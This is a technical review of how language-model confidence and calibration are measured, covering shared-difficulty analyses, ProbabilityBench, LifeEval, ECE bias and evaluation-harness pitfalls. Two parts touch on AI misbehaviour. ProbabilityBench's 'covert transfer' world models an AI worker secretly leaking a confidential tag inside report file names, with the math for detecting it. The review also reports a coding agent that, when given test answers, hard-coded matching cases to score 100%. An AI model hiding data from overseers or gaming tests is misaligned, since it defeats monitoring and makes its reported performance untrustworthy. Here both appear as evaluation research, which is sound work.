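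Factor analysis then finds how few common scales could account for these correlations across all pairs of models. One factor would explain 100% of the variance if all the models ranked the questions identically, while each factor would explain about 5% if 20 models had nothing in common. The last two columns of the table show whether questions that rank high on the main confidence factor also rank high on the main correctness factor.

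| Benchmark | Largest confidence factor (%) | Second factor (%) | Correlation with correctness factor, all questions | Same, without agreed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (facts) | 55 | 29 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 48 | 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LegalBench (contracts) | 36 | 31 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| MathBench (competition problems) | 25 | 12 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| OmniMath (olympiad problems) | 36 | 21 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
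| SciCode (scientific programming) | 37 | 18 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Moran and Whiting conclude that on factual tasks the models share one scale of difficulty and differ mainly in their cut-offs. This fits SQuAD and MMLU-Pro fairly well, but LegalBench has two factors of almost equal size. Moran and Whiting treat the mathematics and code results as exploratory because those data violate the bell-curve assumption. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study of six models, gives some support to the point about cut-offs. Stated confidence in that study was a better guide to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was right.

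A shared scale doesn't by itself rule out self-knowledge, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so even perfect self-knowledge would look largely shared. The last column is meant to address this by leaving out questions on which more than 90% of the models gave the same yes-or-no reply, more than 90% were right, or more than 90% were wrong. Most of the link between confidence and correctness then disappears. Some of that fall is mechanical, because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range and lowers almost any correlation. When the models judged MathBench problems afterwards, the correlation fell only from 0.36 to 0.34, which contradicts the claim that the link collapses on every benchmark. The paper also counts 1,015 contested SQuAD questions but reports sampling only 1,000.

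### Whether the more confident model is right

The pairwise test addresses self-knowledge more directly. For each pair of models and each question, it takes the difference in confidence and the difference in correctness, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. Kendall's τ-b, a rank correlation from −1 to 1, then measures whether the two differences go together. The logic is easiest to see with covariances, where c is confidence and y is correctness:

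cov(c_A − c_B, y_A − y_B) = cov(c_A, y_A) + cov(c_B, y_B) − cov(c_A, y_B) − cov(c_B, y_A)

The first two terms measure how well each model's confidence predicts its own answers, and the last two measure how well it predicts the other model's answers. In the four-question table, all four terms are 0.125, so the total is zero.

The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on OmniMath and 0.072 on MathBench. If two equally good and equally confident models differed in confidence on 30% of questions and, independently, in correctness on 30%, a τ of 0.037 would mean that the more confident model is right about 57% of the time when they differ in both. Confidence is therefore a real but weak signal for choosing between models.

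Even this may not reflect knowledge about particular questions, because a model that always answers no and always fails will produce a high τ against any competent model. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs of models with similar accuracy, τ fell to around zero on every benchmark except MathBench. This leaves fewer pairs, so the comparison could miss a small effect.

They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence with its own correctness label. This removes the last two terms of the formula. Except on MathBench, the shuffled data gave a higher τ than the real data, so each model's confidence substantially predicted whether other models answered correctly. Individuated metacognition would have produced a τ close to the shuffled value, and it would still have appeared among equally accurate models.

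MathBench came closest to this, but the signal was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, with a median τ of 0.129. It was not significant when both models were of the same type. The reasoning models had often solved the problem while assessing whether they could. Moran and Whiting exclude this by definition, which is reasonable if the aim is to find knowledge that precedes an attempt. Most harnesses, however, collect confidence together with an answer, so there is no reason to discount information gained by attempting the problem.

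### What the test could have missed

Yes-or-no replies don't show how sure a model is, so the test misses differences in confidence between two models that both say yes. The replies may also leave out information the model has. On LegalBench, Gemini Flash's own judgement, averaged over 20 samples, predicted its correctness with an AUROC of 0.474, slightly worse than chance. A simple classifier reached 0.788 using counts of features such as hedging words in the question and in the model's reasoning about its confidence. Much of that came from the question, whose features alone gave 0.662.

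The models also have similar knowledge, so there is little individual variation to predict. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched in whether they were right on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a model would be right, using either its own activations or another model's. Over all questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Some self-knowledge may therefore exist inside a model without appearing in what it states.

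Studies disagree on whether models trained to predict behaviour more broadly have an advantage in predicting their own. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same records did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage for two small models.

The best counter-evidence on stated confidence comes from asking models after they attempt a question. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on nine benchmarks and compared a model's right and wrong attempts only on questions that the same number of the other three models had solved. Stated confidence still separated right from wrong attempts with an AUROC of about 0.74. Counting how many of three models solved a question gives only four levels of difficulty, so some of this could still come from models recognizing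 hard questions, though probably not all of it. The result is compatible with Moran and Whiting's, because their models were supposed to judge before trying.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If models lack this kind of self-knowledge, training might supply it. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

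Before training, stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. Afterwards the correlation was 0.73, but the two figures aren't fully comparable because the trained confidence was computed from the model's internal activations instead of written by the model. The training also left the adapted copy of each model unable to answer questions.

The researchers then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option:

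consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy on the question is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it was far too high when the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out arithmetic topic was easy multiplication, which is very close to the additions and harder multiplications used in training. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medicine or academic subjects, their confidence tracked consistency again. Across individual questions, confidence also tracked accuracy less and consistency more as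 the distance from the training data grew.

Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn from a model's past results, and consistency tracking to a model reading its own state. This distinction is sensible, and it means the correlation with accuracy isn't better evidence of introspection, even though it is higher. But consistency may also be largely shared between models. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured how much a model's repeated answers to competition mathematics problems varied. Even among problems the model got right, this variation correlated at 0.44 with the share of other models that failed. Yax and colleagues didn't test whether one model's trained confidence predicts another model's accuracy, so their study can't show whether the consistency signal is specific to each model.

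### The control a harness should run

Moran and Whiting compared a model's own confidence with the average yes-or-no judgement of all the models. On SQuAD, GPT-4o's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.751 for the average. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 0.622 and 0.750. The average did better in six of seven comparisons and was practically tied in the other. The average also included the model's own judgement, and the model's confidence might still add something to it, so these results don't show that a model's own confidence is redundant.

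A harness can test this with two logistic regressions for each model. Write yᵢ for whether the model answered question i correctly, cᵢ for its own confidence, and c̄ᵢ for the average confidence of the other models:

Others only: ln[P(yᵢ = 1) / P(yᵢ = 0)] = α + βc̄ᵢ

Others and own: ln[P(yᵢ = 1) / P(yᵢ = 0)] = α + βc̄ᵢ + γcᵢ

The harness fits both on some of the questions and reports the AUROC and log score of each on the rest. The difference in scores shows how much the model's own confidence adds. In the four-question table, AUROC is 0.875 either way. In the altered version, it rises from 0.5 to 1 when confidence is added. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison for two perceptual tasks, where adding a model's confidence to stimulus strength raised AUROC from 0.952 to 0.970 in one and from 0.908 to 0.922 in the other.

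A positive gain isn't enough to show self-knowledge, because a model's own confidence is also another noisy estimate of the question's difficulty. If every model's confidence were the true difficulty plus independent noise of equal size, adding a fifth estimate to an average of four would cut the variance of the noise by 20%, and adding a twentieth to an average of nineteen would cut it by 5%. The harness should therefore repeat the second regression, replacing cᵢ with the confidence of a spare model that is left out of c̄ᵢ. Only the extra gain from using the model's own confidence instead of the spare's is evidence that the confidence is about the model.

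The other models' confidences can also fail to reflect how hard a question is, as evidently happened on LegalBench, so a second baseline should add the share of other models that answered correctly. Both baselines use replies the harness has already stored, so they need no extra model calls.

The result depends on the comparison models. Close relatives of the tested model probably get many of the same questions right, so their confidences could account for some of what its own confidence predicts and make the gain look smaller. The harness should fix the list of comparison models and publish it with the gain, along with the number of questions on which the models differed in correctness. If two models agree in correctness on 80% of a 500-question test, only about 100 questions can show which model's confidence better reflects its own limits.

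## ProbabilityBench: items whose true probabilities are known

An ordinary test item has one outcome, which can't show what confidence a model should have had. Suppose a paper has a 70% chance of acceptance at a conference, and one model reports 70% while another reports 90%. Under the log score, where lower is better, an acceptance gives the accurate model 0.357 and the overconfident model 0.105. The overconfident model gets the better score 70% of the time. The accurate model does better only on average over many such papers, and nobody knows which real papers had a 70% chance.

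Calibration scores compare averages, so they can miss large errors on individual items. If half the items have a true probability of 50% and the other half 90%, a model that always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, although every report is off by 20 percentage points.

In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by simulating the cases. They wrote the rules that decide each outcome, so they can calculate its exact probability given what the model is told and compare that with the probability the model reports.

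### From hidden factors to an exact probability

Each simulated world has a set of factors with known probabilities and a fixed rule that turns the factors into a yes-or-no outcome. A memo describes some of the factors and leaves out others. Several combinations of factors can fit the same memo, and they may lead to different outcomes. The probability of a "yes" is

P(yes | memo) = P(combinations that fit the memo and give yes) / P(combinations that fit the memo)

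A toy world with two binary factors shows how this works:

| Evidence | Novelty | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | High | 0.35 | Accepted |
| Strong | Low | 0.15 | Rejected |
| Weak | High | 0.10 | Rejected |
| Weak | Low | 0.40 | Rejected |

If the memo says only that the evidence is strong, the first two rows fit it, and the probability of acceptance is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7. If the memo says the evidence is weak, the probability is 0. A reader who must answer yes or no does best by predicting acceptance whenever the evidence is strong, which is wrong for 15% of all papers. This is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate achievable from the memo.

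ProbabilityBench has three worlds. In peer review and credit risk, eight factors with three levels each affect the outcome, along with a random adjustment that never appears in the memo. In the third world, covert transfer, an AI worker may be leaking a confidential one-letter tag. Each of its reports has a file name with 16 random letters, and the worker can hide the tag among them at a position that depends on the report type. The memo gives the file name and a range of m letters that includes the tag.

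Suppose the letter at the relevant position is "h" and falls within the range. If the worker hid the tag, the tag must be "h", which has a probability of 1/26. If it didn't, the letter is "h" with probability 1/26 and the tag falls in the range with probability m/26. The two cases are equally likely beforehand, so

P(hidden tag) = (1/26) / (1/26 + m/26²) = 26 / (26 + m)

This is 87% for a range of four letters and 76% for a range of eight. If the letter is outside the range, the probability is 0.

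These rules don't appear in the memos, and each memo includes eight irrelevant details, such as the number of figures in a paper. Models therefore see example memos with their outcomes and have to work out which details matter. A fixed template always describes a given visible factor with the same phrase, so the wording neither adds nor loses information about the outcome, but this makes the text rather artificial.

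### The distance from the true probability

Dai and colleagues score a report q against the true probability p by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

It is zero only when q = p. For a report of 0.9 when the truth is 0.7,

KL = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154

The score is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. A report of 0.5 is also 20 points off but scores only 0.082, because KL penalises misplaced certainty more heavily.

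KL divergence is the part of the expected log score that a model could avoid by reporting the true probability. When the true probability is 0.7, the expected log score is 0.765 for a report of 0.9 and 0.611 for a report of 0.7, a difference of 0.154. With ordinary items, the true probability is unknown, so nobody can tell how much of a model's log score comes from poor probabilities and how much from unpredictable outcomes.

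A useful baseline is a tester who ignores the memo and always reports the overall frequency of "yes". The table gives this baseline for the medium difficulty setting, calculated from the published frequencies and entropies.

| World | Missing from the memo | Frequency of "yes" (%) | Bayes error (%) | KL of always reporting the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Novelty | 24.1 | 9.1 | 0.36 |
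| Covert transfer | Exact tag | 50.0 | 7.4 | 0.47 |
| Credit risk | Cash buffer | 21.1 | 10.8 | 0.30 |

Like the log score, KL needs a cap on extreme reports. Dai and colleagues set it at 0.001 and 0.999. A model that reports 0 when the true probability is 87% scores 5.6 with this cap but would score 3.6 with a cap of 0.01. The cap changed 731 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 2,700 reports. Many of those reports may have been correct, since the true probability in covert transfer is often 0, but a different cap could still change the ranking.

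### Sixteen models and the effect of examples

Half of the 16 models are decision models, a new type that returns a probability directly instead of writing text. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) describes them as a fast, cheap way to classify text and traces the trend to Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe. The other half are ordinary language models prompted to give the probability of the "yes" outcome. Each model received 25 example memos and then judged 900 new ones per world at the medium setting.

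GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Both are ordinary language models that list at $2 per million input tokens. Perplexity Decider, a decision model that lists at $0.02, was the cheapest in every world. Dai and colleagues identified 14 results that no other model beat on both cost and KL, and 10 of them came from decision models. The researchers don't claim that the differences are statistically significant, and the language models ran with different settings. For example, Terra and Sonnet 5.5 reasoned before answering, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did not.

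In a separate experiment, the number of examples reversed the order of two models. The table shows their average KL in peer review:

| Model | No examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.248 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.199 | 0.411 |

Jev needed 50 examples to do about as well as Luna did with none. Luna's KL roughly doubled, which made Luna worse than the tester who ignores the memo and always reports 24%. In credit risk, both models improved with more examples, Jev more than Luna. In covert transfer, Jev hardly changed, and Luna again did best with no examples.

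One possible reason is that Luna found a rule that fitted the examples and relied on it too much. Fifty memos would include only about 12 accepted papers, and many wrong rules could fit those. Dai and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and Luna's results varied a lot between the three sets of examples. A harness that uses examples in its prompts should therefore keep their number and content the same.

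Known probabilities can also reveal leaked answers. Dai and colleagues had a coding agent write programs to predict the outcomes, and in one condition they gave it the test answers. One program for covert transfer contained a list of 11 file names where the letter matched the tag by accident. The program got 100% on the test, although the expected accuracy from reading the memos alone is at most 98.2%. Scored against the true probabilities, its expected accuracy was 96.2%, because matches like those 11 usually mean that the worker hid the tag.

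### Why a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE

Suppose a model is right on exactly 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence, and a bin contains 20 of them. The expected number of right answers is 14, but chance will often make it 12 or 16. The standard deviation of the bin's accuracy is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.102

The average absolute gap is about 0.8 times this, or 0.08. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so a bin that is 8 points too high doesn't cancel one that is 8 points too low. If all ten bins are like this one, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of 0.08.

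| Answers | Answers per bin, with ten bins | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 0.02 |

The bias is smaller when confidences are close to 0% or 100%, because outcomes vary less there. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found in simulations that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. This makes good models hard to tell apart. With 20 answers per bin, a model whose confidence is 5 points off in every bin has an expected ECE of about 0.09, only 0.01 higher than a perfectly calibrated model. The bias hardly affects the early results on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of the calibration errors were above 70 points. It matters much more for the human tester on ConfidenceBench, whose ECE of 0.053 on 200 questions could easily be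 due to chance.

Fewer bins reduce the noise, but they let more overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. They also recommend two estimators. One subtracts an estimate of the bias, and the other uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises with confidence from bin to bin. They then used each score to choose among three correction methods for ten image classifiers. The second estimator led to what they estimated was the right choice for seven classifiers, and ordinary ECE did for three.

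*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the size of the bias in ECE can differ between models, so subtracting one constant from every model's ECE wouldn't work. *V-ECE* (2026) instead learns a correction to the confidences from some of the answers and measures how much the correction helps on the rest. A poor correction can only lower this estimate, whereas noise raises ECE.

A harness can estimate each model's chance level of ECE by simulation. It keeps the model's stated confidences, randomly marks each answer right or wrong, using the answer's stated confidence as the probability that it is right, and computes the ECE. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of ECEs to expect if the model were perfectly calibrated. An actual ECE within that range is not evidence of miscalibration.

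### Testing the scores themselves

ProbabilityBench can test a scoring method by applying it to the true probabilities, which have no calibration error. Dai and colleagues did this with multicalibration error, which measures miscalibration within subgroups, such as theoretical papers or companies in one sector. The true probabilities scored above zero at every sample size they tried, although the score fell as the sample grew. The score is the largest error among more than 400 combinations of subgroup and confidence bin, so it tends to reflect the noisiest ones. The noise is small on this score's scale. For a combination that contains 5% of 4,000 cases, each with a 50% chance of "yes", the typical error is about 0.002, and the largest of hundreds will be a few times that.

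Estimates of the Bayes error did worse. The methods tested predict each case's outcome from the most similar cases, then convert the error rate into lower and upper limits. Even with 4,000 cases, both limits were often above the true Bayes error, especially when the memo revealed all eight factors, where the true value is 3.4% for peer review and 2.6% for credit risk. For peer review in that setting, the standard formula for the single most similar case gives a lower limit above the true value whenever the prediction error exceeds 6.6%.

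The most likely cause is that the nearest cases are not similar enough. Peer review has 19,683 combinations of paper type and factor levels, but the method has only 2,000 cases to search, since it uses the other 2,000 for testing. The closest match therefore often differs in something that affects the outcome. Removing irrelevant details helped but didn't solve the problem. On real questions, where the true Bayes error is unknown, such an estimate could make a model look close to the best possible result when it could still improve a lot.

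Collecting several outcomes for each item isn't an easy substitute for knowing its probability. If every item has a 50% chance of "yes" and each gets two independent labels, a quarter of the items will show 0%, half will show 50%, and a quarter will show 100%. The items will appear to differ, although their true probabilities are the same. In credit risk, a method fitted to pairs of labels had an average error of 0.017 against the distribution of such pairs, but an error of 0.144 against the distribution of true probabilities.

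### LifeEval: probabilities from life tables

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, take their probabilities from real statistics. A question in their test, LifeEval, gives an American's sex and the age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For a guess k and a radius r, the true probability is

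p = Σ Sᵢ · qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance of surviving to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. Suppose the person is 80, the guess is 81 and the radius is one year. If the yearly chances of death at 80, 81 and 82 were 6%, 7% and 8%, the probability would be 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.07 + 0.94 × 0.93 × 0.08 = 0.196.

Changing the radius changes an item's difficulty without changing its subject. The 11 models' stated confidence rose with the radius, but by less than the true probability did. It averaged 34.2% for the one-year radius, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year radius, when the true probability was 92.0%.

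| Model | Average true probability of the guess (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0 | 79.8 | 0.267 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 59.8 | 0.085 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5 | 53.1 | 0.040 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4 | 57.2 | 0.031 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 53.4 | 0.025 |

The guesses were almost equally good, so differences in accuracy can't explain the differences in ECE. Random outcomes can't explain them either, because Michael and colleagues compare confidence with the true probability instead of with one person's death. This makes LifeEval better than most benchmarks for comparing calibration, although all the tested models date from 2024 and 2025.

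ProbabilityBench's main weakness is that the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' reasoning for signs that they remembered specific values. It found strong evidence in 22.3% of replies overall and in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude Sonnet 3.7's replies showed almost no such evidence and were also well calibrated, so a model can do well without memorising the tables. The tables also apply one year's death rates to every future age, so a model whose estimates allowed for medical progress would lose points for a reasonable assumption.

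ProbabilityBench's worlds are invented, so a model can't have learned their probabilities from real statistics. However, the researchers have released the code with all the rules, so a developer could train a model on them. A harness's maintainers could change the numbers in the rules for each new version and recalculate the probabilities.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) calculates reference probabilities of diabetes from a statistical model fitted to a health survey, with at least 100 respondents for each combination of characteristics used in the fit. These probabilities are estimates. A rate of 30% among 100 people has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, which is too large to tell two good language models apart on a single item.

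### A described world and a model's own answer

ProbabilityBench's prompt asks for the probability that the conference accepts a paper and tells the model not to report confidence in its own choice, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model knows when its own answers are wrong. The uncertainty comes from facts that the memo leaves out. One of the agent's programs for covert transfer, written without access to the test answers, found the rule for the letter's position in the setting where the memo gives the exact tag. If it returned 26/27 for a match instead of 1, its KL in that setting would be zero, so a few lines of Python can get a perfect score there without any self-monitoring.

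Conversely, a model may recognise that it doesn't know a certain date, yet be poor at combining eight factors into a probability. LifeEval comes closer to self-assessment because its questions are about the model's own guess. But the uncertainty is still about when people die, so a model with the right statistics could calculate the answer without examining its own knowledge.

Factual questions have no comparable true probability. "Sydney" is the wrong answer to "What is the capital of Australia?", so a model's 80% confidence in it reflects a gap in the model's knowledge rather than randomness in the answer. The reasonable confidence depends on what the model has learned, so nobody can calculate it from the question.

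A model that gives good probabilities in a simulated world may not do so on real data either. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) introduces another synthetic test with exact probabilities and acknowledges that its templated text covers few real situations. In *Beyond Ranking*, Lin (2026) tested Jev on real search results that human assessors had marked as relevant or not. In one test set, only 66% of the results that Jev gave more than a 90% chance of being relevant were relevant. A simple correction fitted on 2,257 other results removed much of the error. A harness should therefore publish scores on known-probability items separately from its scores for confidence in factual answers, and never average the two.

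## Evaluation software and hosted platforms: what they fix and what they leave open

The builders of a shared calibration harness can start from several open-source tools that already put questions to many models, score the replies and store the results. Three of the best known are lm-evaluation-harness (from the research group EleutherAI), HELM (from Stanford University) and Inspect (from the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI). They support calibration to very different degrees.

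### The calibration scores on offer

lm-evaluation-harness can compute a Brier score, but only for multiple-choice questions and only from token probabilities. According to the code in LM Evaluation Harness' *Metrics*, it takes the log probability ℓ of each option's text and converts these into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

It then sums the squared errors over all the options, so scores run from 0 to 2, as in the multi-option Brier score described earlier.

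This score and the accuracy printed next to it can be based on different answers. The harness reports two accuracies by default. One takes the option with the highest log probability as the model's answer, and the other first divides each log probability by the option's length in characters. Suppose a wrong option has 5 characters and a log probability of −5, and the right option has 20 characters and a log probability of −8. The first method picks the wrong option, while the second picks the right one because −8/20 is higher than −5/5. The Brier score ignores length, so it gives the wrong option a probability of 95% and scores the item 1.81, close to the worst possible. Someone comparing this score with the length-adjusted accuracy would see a right answer scored as a confident error. The problem disappears when the options are single letters, because their lengths are equal.

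The Brier score is also unavailable for many closed models. LM Evaluation Harness's *Chat Templates* states that multiple-choice tasks of this kind don't work with chat-completion APIs, the usual way to access them.

Users who want to measure stated confidence have to write their own prompt, parser and scoring function. The table of built-in metrics in LM Evaluation Harness's *Scoring & Metrics* has no calibration measure. A user can add ECE with two Python functions, one that returns the confidence and correctness of each item and one that sorts them into bins. Two teams that do this separately may well use different formulas under the same name, as earlier papers did.

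HELM's metrics include calibration and selective accuracy, which is accuracy on only the answers the model is surest of. For multiple-choice questions, HELM can send a separate request for each candidate answer and record its log probability and whether it is correct. Scores based on these records need token probabilities, so they have the same problem with closed models. They also don't test the confidence a model states to its users.

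Inspect leaves more to whoever writes each test. UK AISI documents built-in and custom metrics, grading by a second model, and standard errors for clustered questions, such as several about one passage. A test writer can add a calibration score as a custom metric, but the rules that determine the result are then specific to that test. For example, the institute's version of Humanity's Last Exam sets confidence to 100 when one is missing.

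### One prompt edit in lm-evaluation-harness

A test in lm-evaluation-harness is a short text file in YAML, a common configuration format. It specifies the dataset, the prompt, the scores and a version number. Suppose version 1.0 of a test asks for a confidence from 0 to 100, and a function in a separate Python file divides the reply by 100. A maintainer changes the prompt to a scale from 0 to 20 but forgets to update the function.

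A model that used to state 95 out of 100 on every answer now states 19 out of 20, which is the same confidence, but the function converts it to 0.19. If the model is right 80% of the time, its ECE rises from 0.15 to 0.61 and its Brier score from 0.18 to 0.53, even though the model has not changed. AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

The version number doesn't change either, unless the maintainer changes it. LM Evaluation Harness' *Your First Task* tells authors to raise the number after any breaking change and add a note to a changelog. The code in LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Class* reads the number from the file and doesn't compare it with the prompt. Someone with only the headline scores would therefore see two results for version 1.0 with very different calibration.

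According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Entry Points*, the stored record of each run also includes the date, the model's settings, the random seeds, details of the computing environment, and a git hash, which identifies the last committed revision of the code. The hash doesn't cover uncommitted edits or changes to files outside that repository. The best evidence is the sample log, which contains every prompt and reply. The Python function keeps these samples by default, but command-line users have to request the log.

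A correct edit can also fail to take effect. The harness can store finished prompts to save time on later runs, and it looks them up by a key. The inputs to this key include the test name, the number of worked examples and the system instruction, but not the prompt text or version number. Unless the function that builds the key adds these some other way, a run after the edit will load the old prompts. If the maintainer has also corrected the parser to divide by 20, a reply of 95 to an old prompt becomes a confidence of 4.75. The inputs also leave out the choice of items, so a full run could load the prompts from an earlier run on a few selected items. This storage is off by default, and users can refresh it if they know they need to. A harness should at least stop with an error when a confidence is above 1.

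### Changes outside the task file

Users can change what a model sees without editing the test. LM Evaluation Harness' *CLI Reference* describes a suffix on the test's name that selects a different prompt format when the run starts, such as a free reply instead of a choice among letters. Users can also set the system instruction, the number of worked examples and the sampling temperature from the command line. None of these changes affects the version number in the test's file.

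The table summarises what a later reader could find out about each change.

| Change | Effect on the version number | Where the change is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text in the task file | None unless the author raises it | Sample log, if the user saved one |
| Prompt format chosen on the command line | None | Sample log |
| Chat template | None | Sample log, and the experiment tracker if it is on |
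| Parser in a separate Python file | None unless the author raises it | Git hash, if the author committed the edit |
| Judge model | None unless the author raises it | Only where the author of the scorer records it |

By default, lm-evaluation-harness doesn't apply a chat template, the formatting that marks which parts of a prompt come from the user and which from the model. Turning the template on also removes the space that normally precedes the answer and splits any worked examples into separate turns. Kim and Kang's experiments showed that token confidence depends strongly on the text before an answer, so two runs that differ only in this setting may not be comparable. The harness prints a warning if a chat model runs without a template, but it identifies chat models by searching for "inst" or "chat" in the model's settings. Google's gemma-3-27b-it is a chat model with neither in its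 name, so its name alone wouldn't trigger the warning.

Parsers can be hard to judge from their labels. *Scoring & Metrics* includes an example with two parsers called "strict-match" and "flexible-match". The strict one extracts the number after the words "The answer is". The flexible one compares the whole reply with the reference, ignoring capitalization. If the reference is 12 and the model replies "The answer is 12", the strict parser marks the reply right and the flexible one marks it wrong. But the strict parser extracts only the 1 from "The answer is 1,250".

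When a model answers each question several times, another setting determines how those answers become one score. Suppose a model is right in 3 of 10 attempts but wrong in the first. Using only the first attempt gives 0, averaging gives 0.3, and the chance of at least one success in ten gives 1. The guide lists the first attempt as the default, but the code for exact-match scoring specifies the chance of at least one success, so test authors should state this setting.

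A test can also inherit its prompt from a shared template, as LM Evaluation Harness's *Task Configuration Reference* explains. Editing the template changes every test that uses it, even though each test has its own version number. Corrections to a dataset can change a test too, because the test's configuration file usually gives only the dataset's name on Hugging Face and doesn't specify a revision.

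Judge models are the least well documented part of an evaluation. LM Evaluation Harness' *Custom Scorers* leaves users to program any language model that marks answers, and the standard run information describes the tested model rather than the judge. A team that replaced its judge, as Artificial Analysis did twice with AA-Omniscience, could publish the new results under the old version number.

The documentation and the software may not match. LM Evaluation Harness' *Migration Guide* presents the prompt formats as new in version 0.5, but the latest package listed is EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), dated 11 May 2026. Two teams that both report using "lm-evaluation-harness" may therefore have different features and defaults.

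### A version number for comparability

Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for Inspect, has a better numbering scheme. Under its *Task Versioning*, each version has a number and a letter, such as 1-A. The number goes up when results may no longer be comparable with earlier ones, and the letter advances when users have to run the test differently. A new confidence scale would change 1-A to 2-A, while renaming a setting would change it to 1-B. Its *Versioning and Changelog Policy* has contributors write a changelog entry for every change that affects users, and the entry can include the test's version.

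This shows readers which scores they can compare, but a person still has to decide whether a change matters, which is hard to predict for calibration. Confidences hardly changed when Xia and colleagues reworded the instruction to answer, whereas adding one phrase greatly changed o3's calibration error on GSM8K. It would be safer for the software to calculate a fingerprint of the final prompt, which changes whenever the text does, so that maintainers only have to decide how to describe the change.

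### Toolkits that compare methods

LM-Polygraph and UQLM instead hold the model fixed and compare ways of estimating its uncertainty, such as token probabilities and agreement among samples.

LM-Polygraph, first published in 2023, collects many such methods. It scores them by the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve as one discards the least certain ones. Plotting the average quality of the remaining answers against the share discarded gives a curve, and the score compares the areas under three such curves:

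PRR = (A_method − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

If discarding answers at random gives an area of 0.60, a perfect order gives 0.90 and the method gives 0.80, the ratio is (0.80 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60), or about 0.67. Like AUROC, the ratio depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can't replace a calibration score.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *UQLM*, present a Python package from the US healthcare company CVS Health. It is meant for use while a model is answering real questions, when no reference answers exist. It has four families of methods:

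| Family | Source of confidence | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Agreement among several replies | No |
| White-box | Token probabilities | Yes |
| Judge | Ratings by one or more language models | No |
| Ensemble | A weighted average of the others | Depends on the methods included |

Every method returns a number between 0 and 1, but these numbers aren't necessarily probabilities. One black-box method measures how similar the replies are as vectors, and a similarity of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. Two methods can also score the same replies differently. If one reply is "Canberra" and another is "The capital is Canberra", an exact-match method counts a disagreement, while a method that checks for contradictions finds none. A harness could use UQLM to calculate agreement, but it would have to keep the method and number of samples constant and check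 the results against correct answers.

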